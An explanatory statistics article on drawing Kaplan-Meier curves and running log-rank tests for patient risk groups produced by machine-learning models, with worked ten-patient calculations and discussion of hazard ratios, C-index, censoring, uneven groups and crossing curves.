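# Kaplan-Meier curves and log-rank tests for patient groups defined by machine learning

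## How are survival curves drawn and compared for groups defined by a model?

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a death, the return of a tumour or the failure of a machine part. Its best-known plot in medicine is the Kaplan-Meier curve, which falls in steps and estimates the share of a group still free of the event at each time after a starting point such as diagnosis or surgery. Studies with two or more groups usually plot one curve for each and report a p-value from the log-rank test, which tests whether the groups have the same survival. More than 70% of clinical oncology papers use Kaplan-Meier curves, according to *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve*.

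For decades, these figures mostly compared groups that doctors could name in advance, such as the arms of a drug trial or the stages of a cancer. In many recent studies, a machine-learning model uses scans, gene measurements or hospital records to sort patients into high-risk and low-risk groups, and the study ends with a figure in which the two groups' curves separate and the p-value is small. Researchers present this figure as evidence of risk stratification, meaning that the model can sort patients into groups whose prospects really differ. Whether it is good evidence depends a great deal on how the groups were formed. The arithmetic is the same however they were formed, and it can be done by hand.

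### From a model's output to groups

*MRI radiomics-based predictive modeling for risk stratification and prognostication* (Chakrabarty, Rane and colleagues, 2026) is a typical example. It used existing records of 219 patients who had surgery for tongue cancer. Software reduced each patient's MRI scans to 321 numbers describing the tumour's shape, brightness and texture. A model then combined those numbers with the radiologists' readings, the pathology report, the patient's age and the treatment after surgery to produce a single risk score for each patient. A higher score means an earlier expected event, which here is the return of the cancer.

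Sorting patients into risk groups requires a cut-off, the value of the risk score that divides one group from the next. Here the cut-off was the median, so half the patients became "high risk" and half "low risk". The log-rank p-value for recurrence was about 0.000003.

The median is a very common cutoff. *On representing the prognostic value of continuous gene expression biomarkers* covers 39 ovarian cancer papers with Kaplan-Meier curves based on data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data. In 29 of them, researchers split a continuous score, 16 times at the median. Deep-learning papers also use the median. *Anchor-driven Multi-modal Multi-scale Expert Selection for Survival Prediction* (2026), for example, shows curves for five cohorts from the same atlas, each split at the median predicted risk. Some researchers instead split patients into thirds or quarters,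 or use a threshold from an earlier clinical study, as Naeemaee, Harris and colleagues (2026) describe in *Innovations in biomarker stratification for precision oncology*.

Clustering algorithms group patients with similar measurements, without using a risk score. In their basic form, they do not use survival times either. Researchers draw the survival curves afterwards to check whether survival differs between the clusters. A well-known example is diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, a blood cancer in which about 40% of patients respond well to treatment and most of the rest do not. Lee and Lim (2019), in *Review of statistical methods for survival analysis using genomic data*, describe how researchers used patterns of gene activity to divide the disease into two subtypes, then found that survival differed between them.

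A survival tree sorts patients into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the tumour is stage IV or whether the patient is over 60. Patients with the same answers end up in the same leaf, and each leaf is a group. At each split, the algorithm chooses the question that makes survival differ most between the two branches. This difference is often measured with the log-rank statistic, which *Enhanced Survival Trees* (2025) describes as an intuitive splitting rule.

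Leaves often have similar survival, so researchers merge some of them. The software in *PISA* (2025) does this automatically. It runs a log-rank test on every pair of groups, merges the two most similar, and repeats until every remaining pair differs at the 0.05 level. The log-rank test has therefore partly determined the groups before their survival curves are drawn.

### Censoring and the risk set

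This example uses ten invented patients to show the calculations. A model has put five in a high-risk group and five in a low-risk group. The numbers are months from diagnosis to death. A plus sign marks a censored time, meaning that the patient's death had not been observed when follow-up ended, so only a minimum survival time is known.

- High risk: 2, 4, 5+, 7, 10
- Low risk: 6, 9+, 12, 14+, 15+

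The patient at "5+" was alive at five months, but what happened after that is unknown. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, give three common reasons for such censoring: the study may close before the patient has the event, the patient may drop out of contact, or a different event may make further follow-up impossible. In the tongue cancer study, 64 patients had a recurrence during follow-up, and the other 155 (71%) were censored.

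Treating censored patients as if they died when last seen gives a wrong estimate of survival, and so does leaving them out. *Applying Machine Learning to Life Insurance* (Chancel, Bradier and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of four people, two of them censored, whose true survival times average 5.775. The first method lowers the average to 4.6, and the second lowers it to 5.05.

A researcher may reduce survival to a yes-or-no outcome, such as being alive at five years, in order to use ordinary classification software. Shi, Horiguchi and Lu (2024), in *Suggestions on Using Machine Learning Models*, warn that this discards the information in the individual survival times. The five-year status of patients censored before then is also unknown, and either removing them or assuming they were alive can bias the result.

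The solution is to include each patient for exactly as long as that patient was under observation. At any time, the risk set consists of the patients still under observation and free of the event just before that time. The patient at "5+" is in the risk set at months 2 and 4, as someone who could have died but did not, and is no longer in it from month 6 on. The Kaplan-Meier curve and the log-rank test both use the number of events and the number of patients in the risk set at each event time.

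### The Kaplan-Meier curve

The curve is named after Kaplan and Meier (1958), who had both patients and vacuum tubes in mind when they wrote *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*. Their method divides survival time into short intervals and estimates the probability of surviving each one from the subjects still under observation.

Kaplan and Meier illustrate this with a laboratory that wants to estimate the share of items that last two years. It puts 100 items on test at the start of one year. Seventy fail in that year, and 15 of the remaining 30 fail in the next. At the start of the second year, the laboratory adds 1,000 new items, of which 750 fail within twelve months. The new items have been running for only one year, but they help estimate first-year survival. Of all 1,100 items, 280 survived their first year, a share of 0.255. Of the 30 older items that entered a second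 year, 15 survived it, a share of 0.5. Multiplying the two shares gives an estimate of 0.127. If the laboratory had dropped the 250 new items still running at one year, it would have got 15 out of 850, or 0.018, which Kaplan and Meier rightly call absurd.

With patients the steps run from one event time to the next. If $d_i$ patients have the event at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ patients are in the risk set, then the estimated chance of getting past $t_i$ is $1 - d_i/n_i$. The estimated share still free of the event at time $t$ is the product of all such factors up to then:

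$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

In the high-risk group, all five patients are at risk at month 2 and one dies, so the curve drops from 1 to 4/5, or 0.8. At month 4, one of the remaining four dies, so the curve drops to 0.8 × 3/4, or 0.6. At month 5, a patient is censored, which leaves the curve at 0.6 but reduces the risk set to two patients. One of them dies at month 7, which halves the curve to 0.3. The last patient dies at month 10, and the curve reaches 0.

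The low-risk curve drops to 0.8 at month 6. The patient censored at month 9 leaves three at risk at month 12, when a death lowers the curve to 0.8 × 2/3, or 0.53. The curve stays there until month 15, when follow-up of the last patient ends. After that it is undefined, and Kaplan and Meier say only that survival lies between 0 and the last value. When a death and a censoring fall in the same month (none do here), they count the death first.

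The median survival is the time at which the curve reaches 0.5, when half the group has had the event. It is 7 months for the high-risk group. The low-risk group has no median survival because its curve stays above 0.5.

Each later step in the curve is estimated from fewer patients. Kaplan and Meier give an approximate variance for the curve at a given time, which is the square of its height times the sum of $d_i/[n_i(n_i-d_i)]$ over the event times so far. For the high-risk group at month 7, the variance is 0.057, so the standard error is 0.24 on an estimate of 0.3. For the low-risk group at month 12, the standard error is 0.25 on an estimate of 0.53. Ten patients is a very small sample, but large studies also often have only a handful of patients left at the right-hand end of a curve, so Clark and colleagues suggest cutting the plot off before the end of follow-up.

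### The log-rank test

The two curves look far apart. A formal comparison needs a measure of how much they would differ by chance, and the usual one goes back to Mantel (1966), in *Evaluation of survival data and two new rank order statistics*. Mantel made a small table for each event time, with the two groups as rows and "had the event" and "did not" as columns, then added up the tables.

The null hypothesis of the test is that survival is identical in all the groups, at every time and not just on average. Suppose that it is true. Then whenever a patient dies, everyone in the risk set was equally likely to have been the one, and the group label is irrelevant. At month 2 there are ten patients at risk, five of them high-risk, so the death had a 5 in 10 chance of falling in the high-risk group. The expected count there is 0.5. In general, with $n_{1i}$ high-risk patients among the $n_i$ at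 risk and $d_i$ events at time $t_i$, the expected count and its variance are

$$E_i = d_i\,\frac{n_{1i}}{n_i}, \qquad V_i = d_i\,\frac{n_{1i}}{n_i}\left(1-\frac{n_{1i}}{n_i}\right)\frac{n_i-d_i}{n_i-1}$$

The variance comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing names from a hat without putting them back. When only one patient has the event at a given time, the last fraction equals 1. The sums for the ten patients are as follows.

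| Month | High-risk patients at risk | All patients at risk | High-risk deaths | Expected | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 4 | 1.81 | 1.11 |

The high-risk group had O = 4 deaths where E = 1.81 would be expected under the null hypothesis, with V = 1.11. The log-rank statistic is

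$$\chi^2 = \frac{(O-E)^2}{V} = \frac{(4-1.81)^2}{1.11} = 4.30$$

Starting from the low-risk group gives the same answer, since its deaths are below the expected number by the same 2.19. Under the null hypothesis, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so the p-value, the probability of a value of 4.30 or more, is about 0.04.

Another textbook's formula may give a different result. Bland and Altman (2004), in *The logrank test*, prefer a simpler statistic, the sum over the groups of (O − E)²/E, because it extends easily to several groups. For these ten patients it is 3.78, with a p-value of 0.052. Two respectable versions of the test therefore give p-values on opposite sides of the customary 0.05 threshold, which is a fair reason not to give the threshold much weight when events are few.

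The calculation is similar for more than two groups, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus one. When the groups have a natural order, such as low, middle and high risk, Clark and colleagues recommend a test for trend, which has more power. Both tests work best when one group has the higher risk throughout follow-up. If the curves cross, early and late differences cancel in the sum O − E, and either test can easily miss a real difference.

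### The hazard ratio

Studies usually report the hazard ratio to show how different two groups are, because a p-value does not measure this. The hazard ratio is the event rate among patients still at risk in one group divided by the same rate in the other. A value of 1 means no difference. To estimate the hazard ratio quickly from the log-rank totals, researchers divide the ratio of observed to expected events in one group by the same ratio in the other. *Meta‐Analysis Using Time‐to‐Event Data* gives an example with 34 observed and 28 expected events in one group and 24 observed and 29.9 expected in the other, for a hazard ratio of 1.51.

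For the ten patients the estimate is (4/1.81)/(2/4.19), or about 4.6. At any moment, high-risk patients who are still alive appear to be dying at more than four times the rate of low-risk ones. Six deaths are too few to estimate this ratio precisely. The standard error of its logarithm is roughly $\sqrt{1/E_1 + 1/E_2}$, which is 0.89 here and gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 26. The interval includes 1, although the p-value was 0.04. Both the interval and the p-value are approximations, and with so few events they need not agree.

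Most published hazard ratios come from a Cox model, a regression in which a patient's event rate is a baseline rate, which can change over time, multiplied by $e^{X\beta}$. X is a characteristic of the patient and β is its coefficient. If X is 1 for the high-risk group and 0 for the low-risk group, the hazard ratio is $e^\beta$. (Lee and Lim's review at one point mistakenly describes β itself as the ratio.) A single hazard ratio summarises the comparison well only if the ratio stays roughly constant during follow-up. *On comparison of net survival curves* notes that when no two events happen at the same time, the log-rank test is identical to the score test, one of the standard tests of β = 0, in a Cox model with the group label as its only variable. Reporting a Cox p-value alongside the log-rank p-value for the same two groups therefore adds very little.

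### What the p-value takes for granted

In a randomised trial, chance assigns the groups before anyone has had an event, so a patient's outcome cannot influence which group they join. Clark and colleagues work through a trial of 164 patients with lung cancer who, after surgery, received radiotherapy either alone or with chemotherapy. There were 54 relapses in the combined-treatment group, compared with 70.6 expected under the null hypothesis, and 70 in the radiotherapy-only group, compared with 53.4 expected. The log-rank statistic is 9.1 and the hazard ratio is 0.58. If the chemotherapy did nothing, only chance could separate the curves, and the p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Random assignment also balances age, stage and everything else between the groups on average, so a difference too large to put down to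 chance is evidence that the treatment had an effect.

A learned grouping has no such guarantee. The model assigns patients to the high-risk group based on their characteristics, so the groups differ in many ways at once and the curves describe prognosis, not a causal effect. The same is true of cancer stage, and survival curves by stage are widely accepted. A more serious problem is that a model may have learned its groups from the same deaths that the log-rank test then counts, whereas doctors assign stage at diagnosis.

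The 5-in-10 chance at month 2 assumes that the labels were assigned without regard to who would die. Suppose we ignore the model and label the patients with the five shortest times (2, 4, 5+, 6 and 7) "high risk". The log-rank statistic for the same ten patients rises to 8.07 and the p-value falls to about 0.005, even though the labels contain no information about the patients beyond their outcomes. No study labels patients this way, but a flexible model with access to the outcomes can partly reproduce the effect. The first condition for the p-value is therefore that the groups were fixed without using the outcomes being tested.

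The p-value is also valid only if censoring is unrelated to prognosis within each group, an assumption that Kaplan and Meier say "deserves careful scrutiny", and if there are enough events, because the chi-squared distribution is a large-sample approximation that is poor when a group is tiny. Bland and Altman add that patients who joined the study early and late should have the same survival prospects, and that the events should have happened at the recorded times.

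Machine learning has a standard way to keep groups and outcomes apart, which is to divide the patients. The model learns from the training data. The researchers compare versions of it, and choose its settings, on the validation data. The test data stay out of sight until every choice is final, and only then serve to measure how well the model does. (Medical papers often say "validation" for this last step, so the word alone doesn't tell a reader which data were used.)

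When there are too few patients to set some aside for testing, researchers use cross-validation. They split the patients into, say, five folds, train the model on four, apply it to the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been left out once. Each patient then has an out-of-fold prediction, made by a model trained without that patient. Chakrabarty and colleagues did this with five folds, and ran threefold cross-validation within each training portion to choose among twelve settings of the model. For their Kaplan-Meier curves, they grouped patients by out-of-fold risk score and chose the median as the cut-off because it can be set without using outcomes.

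The cut-off can come from the training patients too. In each round, the lung cancer study *Image analysis reveals molecularly distinct patterns of TILs in NSCLC* held out 30% of the patients and used the median score of the other 70% to decide which of the held-out patients were high-risk. Patients can also be split into training and test sets by date. *Cure-Fraction Random Survival Forests* (2026) used the log-rank rule to grow a survival tree from breast cancer patients diagnosed between 2000 and 2009. The tree defines three groups, and their survival curves were drawn only from patients diagnosed between 2010 and 2013.

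## What does a small log-rank p-value show about the separation of risk?

Even when a study has kept groups and outcomes apart in one of these ways, so that its log-rank p-value is valid, researchers tend to draw more from the p-value than it can support. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Together, Then Apart*, predicted survival in five cancers from microscope images and gene activity, and plotted curves for the predicted high-risk and low-risk patients. The p-values ranged from about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.03, and Liu and colleagues describe the fact that all five were below 0.05 as "confirming effective survival stratification". Yin, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *A Flow Model with Low-Rank Transformers for Incomplete Multimodal Survival Analysis*, obtained a p-value of 0.0044 for 453 lung cancer patients. They took it as a sign of "genuine differences in underlying disease trajectories" and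 offered it as an assessment of the model's clinical utility.

"Effective stratification" could mean that average survival differs between the groups, that it differs by a lot, or that the model sorts individual patients well. The log-rank test tests only whether survival differs at all. A very small p-value can come from a difference too small for doctors to act on, or from a model that puts nearly as many patients in the wrong group as in the right one.

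### The p-value mixes effect size with the number of events

The test compares O − E with its standard error, √V. When the two groups are about equal in size, each event adds about a quarter to V, as the first rows of the ten-patient table showed, so D events give V ≈ D/4. If the hazard ratio (HR) is not too far from 1, O − E is about V times its logarithm. The expected value of the test statistic, in standard errors, is therefore

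$$z \approx \frac{\sqrt{D}}{2}\,\ln \mathrm{HR}$$

The same z can come from a large effect with few events or a small effect with many. The p-value of 0.0044 in the lung cancer study corresponds to z = 2.85. That would mean a hazard ratio of about 3.1 with 25 events, 1.8 with 100 events, and only 1.2 with 1,000 events (more than that study could have had). A reader who doesn't know the number of events can't tell from the p-value which of these hazard ratios applies.

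Solving for D gives Schoenfeld's formula, which statisticians use to plan trials. For two equal groups, a two-sided threshold of 0.05 and 80% power (an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real), the number of events needed is

$$D = \frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\ln \mathrm{HR})^2}$$

Here 1.96 is the z-value at the threshold, and 0.84 is the extra margin needed for 80% of studies to pass it. The formula gives about 65 events for a hazard ratio of 2 and about 940 for a hazard ratio of 1.2. *Empirical comparison of win ratio and joint frailty models* (2025) has a worked example for a heart-failure trial in which the event is death or hospital admission. The trial would need 1,156 events to detect a hazard ratio of about 0.85. About 54% of patients were expected to have an event, so it would need about 2,140 patients.

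Trial planners use the formula to avoid missing an effect. For risk groups, it is more useful for showing that a large enough cohort will make almost any difference significant. If a model were tested on a national registry with 20,000 events, a hazard ratio of 1.05 would typically give a p-value of about 0.0006, although the two curves would be hard to tell apart.

In a small study with 20 events, the estimated hazard ratio has to be at least 2.4 to reach significance. If the true hazard ratio is 1.5, the study will either miss the difference or exaggerate it, and the exaggerated results are more likely to be published. Sometimes, though, a small p-value does accompany a large effect. The tongue cancer study had 64 recurrences, a median split and a p-value of about 0.000003, which together imply a hazard ratio of roughly 3.

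Statisticians generally accept these points. *Understanding statistical analysis in randomized trials*, a guide for reviewers, says that the 0.05 threshold has no special property beyond being "a nice fraction in base 10", and recommends reporting the exact p-value with a confidence interval.

### Measuring how well a score sorts patients

The usual measure of sorting is the C-index, or concordance index, which Harrell and colleagues proposed in 1982. It is the share of comparable pairs of patients that the risk score puts in the right order. Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *The C-index Multiverse*, set out the definition. A pair is comparable if it is known which of the two patients had the event first, which requires the earlier of the two times to be an event and not a censoring. The pair is concordant if that patient also had the higher score. With $t_i$ for a patient's time,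 $\delta_i = 1$ if it ended in an event (0 if censored) and $r_i$ for the risk score,

$$\hat C = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } \delta_i = 1,\; t_i < t_j \text{ and } r_i > r_j}{\text{number of pairs with } \delta_i = 1 \text{ and } t_i < t_j}$$

A C-index of 1 means the model ranks patients' risk perfectly, and random scores would give 0.5. The C-index measures only order, so it would stay the same if the model doubled every patient's predicted risk. Calibration therefore needs a separate check.

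Liu and colleagues report both measures for their five cancers. The C-indices are averages over five cross-validation folds.

| Cancer | Patients | Log-rank p-value | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 868 | 0.0026 | 0.726 |
| Bladder | 359 | 0.00025 | 0.662 |
| Stomach | 318 | 0.0089 | 0.613 |
| Colon and rectum | 296 | 0.030 | 0.685 |
| Kidney | 340 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.778 |

The cancers rank differently by p-value than by C-index. The p-value for bladder cancer is a tenth of the one for breast cancer, yet the model orders breast cancer patients better. Colorectal cancer has the largest p-value but the third-best C-index of the five. The C-indices vary a good deal from fold to fold, so small differences between cancers mean little. For stomach cancer, the model misorders about 39% of comparable pairs, which is better than chance and may be respectable for a hard problem, but the word "effective"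 somewhat overstates this result.

### From the hazard ratio to a pair of patients

There is a simple way to translate a hazard ratio into sorting. Take one patient from each group while both are still alive. If the hazard ratio is 2, the high-risk patient is dying at twice the rate of the other. The odds are therefore 2 to 1 that the high-risk patient will be the first to die. If hazards are proportional, meaning that the ratio stays the same throughout follow-up, the odds never change, and

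$$P(\text{high-risk patient fails first}) = \frac{\mathrm{HR}}{1+\mathrm{HR}}$$

Thompson and Reid (2021), in *The hazard ratio is interpretable as an odds or a probability*, give a short proof. If the low-risk group's survival curve is S(t), proportional hazards make the high-risk group's curve S(t) raised to the power HR. The chance that the high-risk patient outlives the other is the average of that quantity over the low-risk patient's possible times of death. Writing u for S(t), the average becomes

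$$\int_0^1 u^{\mathrm{HR}}\,du = \frac{1}{1+\mathrm{HR}}$$

and the chance of failing first is what remains. Reid suspected the link in 2000, when she noticed in simulations that samples with the same hazard ratio also had the same C-index. According to *Long Run Non‐Transitivity of Win Ratio and How to Rule It Out*, the relationship holds only for a hazard ratio from a model with the group label as its sole variable. A hazard ratio adjusted for age or stage cannot be converted in this way.

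The formula covers mixed pairs, which have one patient from each group. Two patients with the same label are tied because the label cannot order them, and tied pairs usually get half credit. With this convention, the C-index for two equal groups is half the mixed-pair probability plus a quarter (Brentnall and Cuzick, 2016, *Use of the concordance index for predictors of censored survival data*). It therefore cannot exceed 0.75, even if every high-risk patient dies before every low-risk one. The table below applies these formulas to a few hazard ratios.

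| Hazard ratio | Events for 80% power | High-risk patient fails first | C-index of the two-group label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 940 | 55% | 0.52 |
| 1.5 | 190 | 60% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 65 | 67% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 26 | 75% | 0.63 |
| 5 | 12 | 83% | 0.67 |

Even with a hazard ratio of 3, which most researchers would welcome, the patient from the higher-risk group fails second in one mixed pair in four. The table also helps to explain why a modest hazard ratio can be valuable in a drug trial but inadequate for a risk model. A treatment with a hazard ratio of 0.85 lowers the event rate of everyone who takes it, which can prevent many deaths. But when two risk groups have the same ratio between them, the model barely separates their risk, and the patient from the higher-risk group fails first in only 54% of mixed pairs.

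The C-index depends heavily on the rule for ties when the "score" is just a group label. The ten invented patients from the last section form 33 comparable pairs. The high-risk patient died first in 17 of them, the low-risk patient died first in 2, and both patients had the same label in the other 14. Half credit for ties gives a C-index of 24/33, or 0.73. The formula above gives no credit for ties, so it gives 17/33, or 0.52. Leaving out tied pairs gives 17/19, or 0.89. All three versions are in use. Sierra and colleagues found that R and Python packages treat ties and censoring differently, so seemingly identical calculations can give different answers. They also repeat a warning from Sonabend and colleagues about "C-hacking", in which researchers choose the version that makes their own model look better. It is safer to compute the C-index from the continuous score, which has few ties and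 keeps the ranking within each group that is lost when a cut-off is applied.

Censoring also affects the C-index, because pairs in which the earlier time is censored are left out. With short follow-up, the index therefore mostly measures how well the score orders early events. Brentnall and Cuzick point out that many predictors weaken with time. In breast cancer, for example, some tumour features matter less once a patient has survived for some years. When predictors weaken in this way, short follow-up makes the usual C-index too high. Uno and colleagues' version helps by giving extra weight to pairs that were likely to be lost to censoring, but it cannot correct for years in which no patient was observed.

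### A p-value of one in a billion with poor sorting

Krstajic (2016), in *Why comparing survival curves between two prognostic subgroups may be misleading*, uses a simulation to show that the difference in survival between two groups can be statistically significant even when the groups sort patients poorly. He generated 400 high-risk and 400 low-risk patients. Each group's survival times followed its own exponential distribution, which has a constant event rate, and there was no censoring. After five years, 82 of the high-risk patients (20.5%) and 143 of the low-risk patients (35.75%) were still alive.

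Of the 575 patients who died within five years, 318 had the high-risk label, which gives the label a sensitivity of 0.553 as a forecast of death in that period. Of the 225 survivors, 143 had the low-risk label, for a specificity of 0.636.

Krstajic does not report a hazard ratio, a p-value or a C-index for these patients, but his figures allow approximations of all three. With constant event rates, the hazard ratio is the ratio of the logarithms of the two survival shares, ln 0.205 / ln 0.3575, or about 1.54. All 800 patients eventually have the event, so z is about (√800 / 2) × ln 1.54, or 6.1, and the p-value is about 10⁻⁹. A pair with one patient from each group is in the right order 61% of the time, so the C-index of the two-group label is about 0.55.

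The evidence that survival differs between the groups is very strong, but the labels sort patients by risk only slightly better than chance. Used as five-year forecasts, the labels are right for 461 of the 800 patients (58%). Predicting that every patient would die within five years would have been right for 72%.

A gap of 15 percentage points in five-year survival could be useful to a company planning a trial, which might want to recruit from the high-risk group because events come sooner there. But a doctor would be wrong to tell a low-risk patient not to worry, since 64% of that group died within five years.

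### Are the curves wrong unless the population's survival is known?

Krstajic draws the more radical conclusion that Kaplan-Meier plots of risk groups can mislead whenever the survival rate of the wider population is unknown. The medical statisticians Patrick Royston and Douglas Altman had strongly recommended these plots, on the grounds that wider separation between the curves means better discrimination.

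His argument borrows from diagnostic testing. When doctors test for a disease, the share of positive results that are correct depends on how common the disease is, even if the sensitivity and specificity of the test stay the same. Here the "disease" is dying within five years, and the "test" is the risk label. If π is the share of the population that dies within five years, survival in the two groups is

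$$S_{\text{high}} = \frac{(1-\text{spec})(1-\pi)}{(1-\text{spec})(1-\pi)+\text{sens}\cdot\pi}$$

$$S_{\text{low}} = \frac{\text{spec}\,(1-\pi)}{\text{spec}\,(1-\pi)+(1-\text{sens})\,\pi}$$

Survival in both risk groups depends on the population's survival rate. Krstajic keeps the sensitivity and specificity from his simulation and varies the population's five-year survival. If it is 10%, the formulas give 6.8% survival in the high-risk group and 13.6% in the low-risk group. If it is 50%, they give 39.7% and 58.7%, and if it is 90%, they give 85.6% and 92.8%. The gap between the groups is therefore about 7 percentage points at 10% and 90%, but 19 points at 50%. A Kaplan-Meier plot of the 800 patients gives 20.5% and 35.75% regardless of the population's survival rate. Krstajic therefore wants researchers to calculate group survival from that rate, and to report only sensitivity and specificity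 when it is unknown.

Krstajic's algebra is right, but it does not show that the curves are wrong. In the simulated sample, overall five-year survival is 28.125%. Putting that figure into the formulas gives 20.5% and 35.75%, which Krstajic's table confirms are the Kaplan-Meier values. The curves are correct estimates for the population the patients came from. They may be wrong for a population with better or worse survival, but the same is true of survival curves for cancer stages or trial arms. Krstajic's argument is stronger when he says that validation datasets seldom represent the patients a model is meant for.

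Krstajic's remedy treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of the model, but they can change with the event rate. Suppose a better treatment cuts everyone's event rate by the same factor, so that 90% of patients survive five years. The model, the cut-off, the hazard ratio of 1.54 and the equal split between the groups stay the same. Five-year survival is then about 88% in the high-risk group and 92% in the low-risk group, a gap of 4 percentage points, whereas his formulas gave 7. Sensitivity rises from 0.55 to 0.60, and specificity falls from 0.64 to 0.51.

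His formulas would fit better if the new population had higher survival because fewer of its patients had aggressive tumours. Fewer patients would then also be labelled high-risk (about 38%, on his figures). We cannot tell from the original sample which of these situations will arise elsewhere. Group survival, sensitivity and specificity can all differ in a new population, and the only way to find out whether they do is to follow patients there.

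### Groups of very unequal size

The examples so far had groups of equal or similar size, which a median split guarantees. Other cut-offs, clustering algorithms and survival trees can produce uneven groups, which make a real difference harder to detect. The 4 in Schoenfeld's formula is the value of 1/[p(1 − p)] for an even split, where p is the share of patients in one group. For a hazard ratio of 2, the number of events needed rises from 65 with an even split to about 180 if one group has 10% of the patients, and to about 1,650 if it has 1%. These numbers are rough. *Sample size and power calculations for causal inference with time-to-event outcomes* (2026) shows that the formula can underestimate or overestimate the number of patients needed when the groups are unequal.

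The hazard ratio behaves differently, and can become very large when one group is tiny. Branders and Dupont (2014), in *A balanced hazard ratio for risk group evaluation from survival data*, demonstrate this with Gene76, a risk score based on the activity of 76 genes, in 344 women with breast cancer. The event is the spread of the cancer to another part of the body. Moving the cut-off produced results like these:

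| Low-risk / high-risk patients | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Log-rank statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 188 / 156 | 5.7 (3.7 to 8.7) | 63.3 |
| 82 / 262 | 9.0 (3.7 to 22.1) | 50.0 |
| 341 / 3 | 9.4 (2.9 to 30.4) | 3.0 |

The best grouping by hazard ratio alone puts three women in the high-risk group and the other 341 in the low-risk group. It is nearly useless for prognosis because it does not separate those 341 patients by risk. The C-index that Branders and Dupont use does not reveal this problem either, because it leaves out tied pairs. It is 0.90 for this grouping, but would be barely above 0.5 if ties received half credit.

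All these figures overstate the score's performance, because researchers had built Gene76 from this same dataset. Branders and Dupont therefore applied the cut-off with the highest hazard ratio to 282 other patients. Four of them fell in the high-risk group, and the hazard ratio was 0.95 (p = 0.96).

Their alternative, the balanced hazard ratio, compares each group with all the patients together. If the event rate of all patients is $h_0(t)$, the model gives the high-risk group a rate of $h_0(t)\,e^{\beta}$ and the low-risk group a rate of $h_0(t)/e^{\beta}$. The balanced hazard ratio is $e^{\beta}$, and its square is the hazard ratio between the high-risk and low-risk groups. When nearly everyone is in one group, that group's survival is almost the same as everyone's, which pulls the balanced hazard ratio towards 1.

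Branders and Dupont also picked a cut-off by maximising the balanced ratio in the original patients. In the other 282 patients, this cut-off gave 182 high-risk and 100 low-risk patients, with a balanced ratio of 1.49 and a log-rank statistic of 12.0. The published Gene76 cut-off gave a balanced ratio of 1.40 and a log-rank statistic of 10.2, but its ordinary hazard ratio was slightly better (2.77 against 2.56). The new method therefore gains little here, and its main benefit is ruling out absurd splits.

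However, a penalty for small groups is not always desirable. If a model could reliably find the 3% of patients who will relapse within a year, doctors would want to know about them, even if the model did not separate the other 97% by risk. The three-patient group was a problem because it had so few patients, not because it was a small share of the total. When groups are very uneven in size, it is sensible to look at the number of events in the smaller group and the width of the confidence interval before the hazard ratio.

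### Curves that cross

A small p-value can accompany a trivial difference in risk. A serious difference can also give a large p-value, often because there are too few events. With 20 events in two equal groups, the test would miss a true hazard ratio of 2 about two times in three. Enrolling more patients would fix that shortage, but it might not help if the curves cross, because early and late differences then cancel in the total of observed minus expected events (O − E).

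An invented example with 100 patients in each group shows how complete the cancellation can be. The doctors record deaths at two yearly visits.

| Year | High-risk deaths / at risk | Low-risk deaths / at risk | Expected high-risk deaths | O − E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 / 100 | 20 / 100 | 30 | +10 |
| 2 | 14 / 60 | 42 / 80 | 24 | −10 |

After one year, 60% of the high-risk group and 80% of the low-risk group are alive. After two years, the figures are 46% and 38%. The total of O − E is zero, so the log-rank statistic is 0 and the p-value is 1. The first year alone would have given a statistic of 9.5 and a p-value of 0.002. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the overall result that the two groups had equal survival.

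Published survival curves often cross. *Statistical Inference Methods for Two Crossing Survival Curves* cites a review by Kristiansen of 175 survival studies in five journals. Curves crossed in 47% of the studies, and 70% of those used the log-rank test anyway. Some crossings are harmless, since two nearly identical curves will touch by chance. *On null hypotheses in survival analysis* (2018) reports simulations in which the log-rank test lost hardly any power when event rates crossed near the end of follow-up, but considerable power when they crossed earlier.

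Event rates can also cross when survival curves do not, as *A Maximum Weighted Logrank Test in Detecting Crossing Hazards* (2021) points out. If many high-risk patients die early and the remaining ones then have a lower event rate than the low-risk group, the high-risk curve may still stay below the low-risk curve throughout. This can easily happen with a model that has mainly learned to recognise patients who are close to death.

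Weighted log-rank tests are alternatives that multiply each O − E by a weight before adding them up. *Adaptive Weight Selection for Time‐To‐Event Data Under Non‐Proportional Hazards* describes the popular Fleming-Harrington weights, which are a power of the pooled survival curve (the curve for all patients together) times a power of one minus that curve. With both powers at zero, every weight is 1 and the test is the ordinary one. In the two-year example, weighting by the pooled curve gives year 1 a weight of 1 and year 2 a weight of 0.7, and the statistic is 0.6 (p = 0.43). Weighting by one minus the pooled curve gives year 1 a weight of 0, and the statistic is 12.1 (p = 0.0005).

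In that second, impressive-looking result, the "high-risk" patients do better because the test disregards the 40 who died in the first year. Weights are therefore a good choice only if researchers know beforehand when the difference should appear, as the systematic review *Methods for non-proportional hazards in clinical trials* also notes. Otherwise, they can use a combination test such as MaxCombo, which runs several weighted tests and bases the result on the strongest, with a correction for that selection. *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* reports that weighted and combination tests can have more power than the ordinary test when hazards are far from proportional, and somewhat less when they are proportional. Both can also reject the null hypothesis when event rates differ for a while but the survival curves show no benefit.

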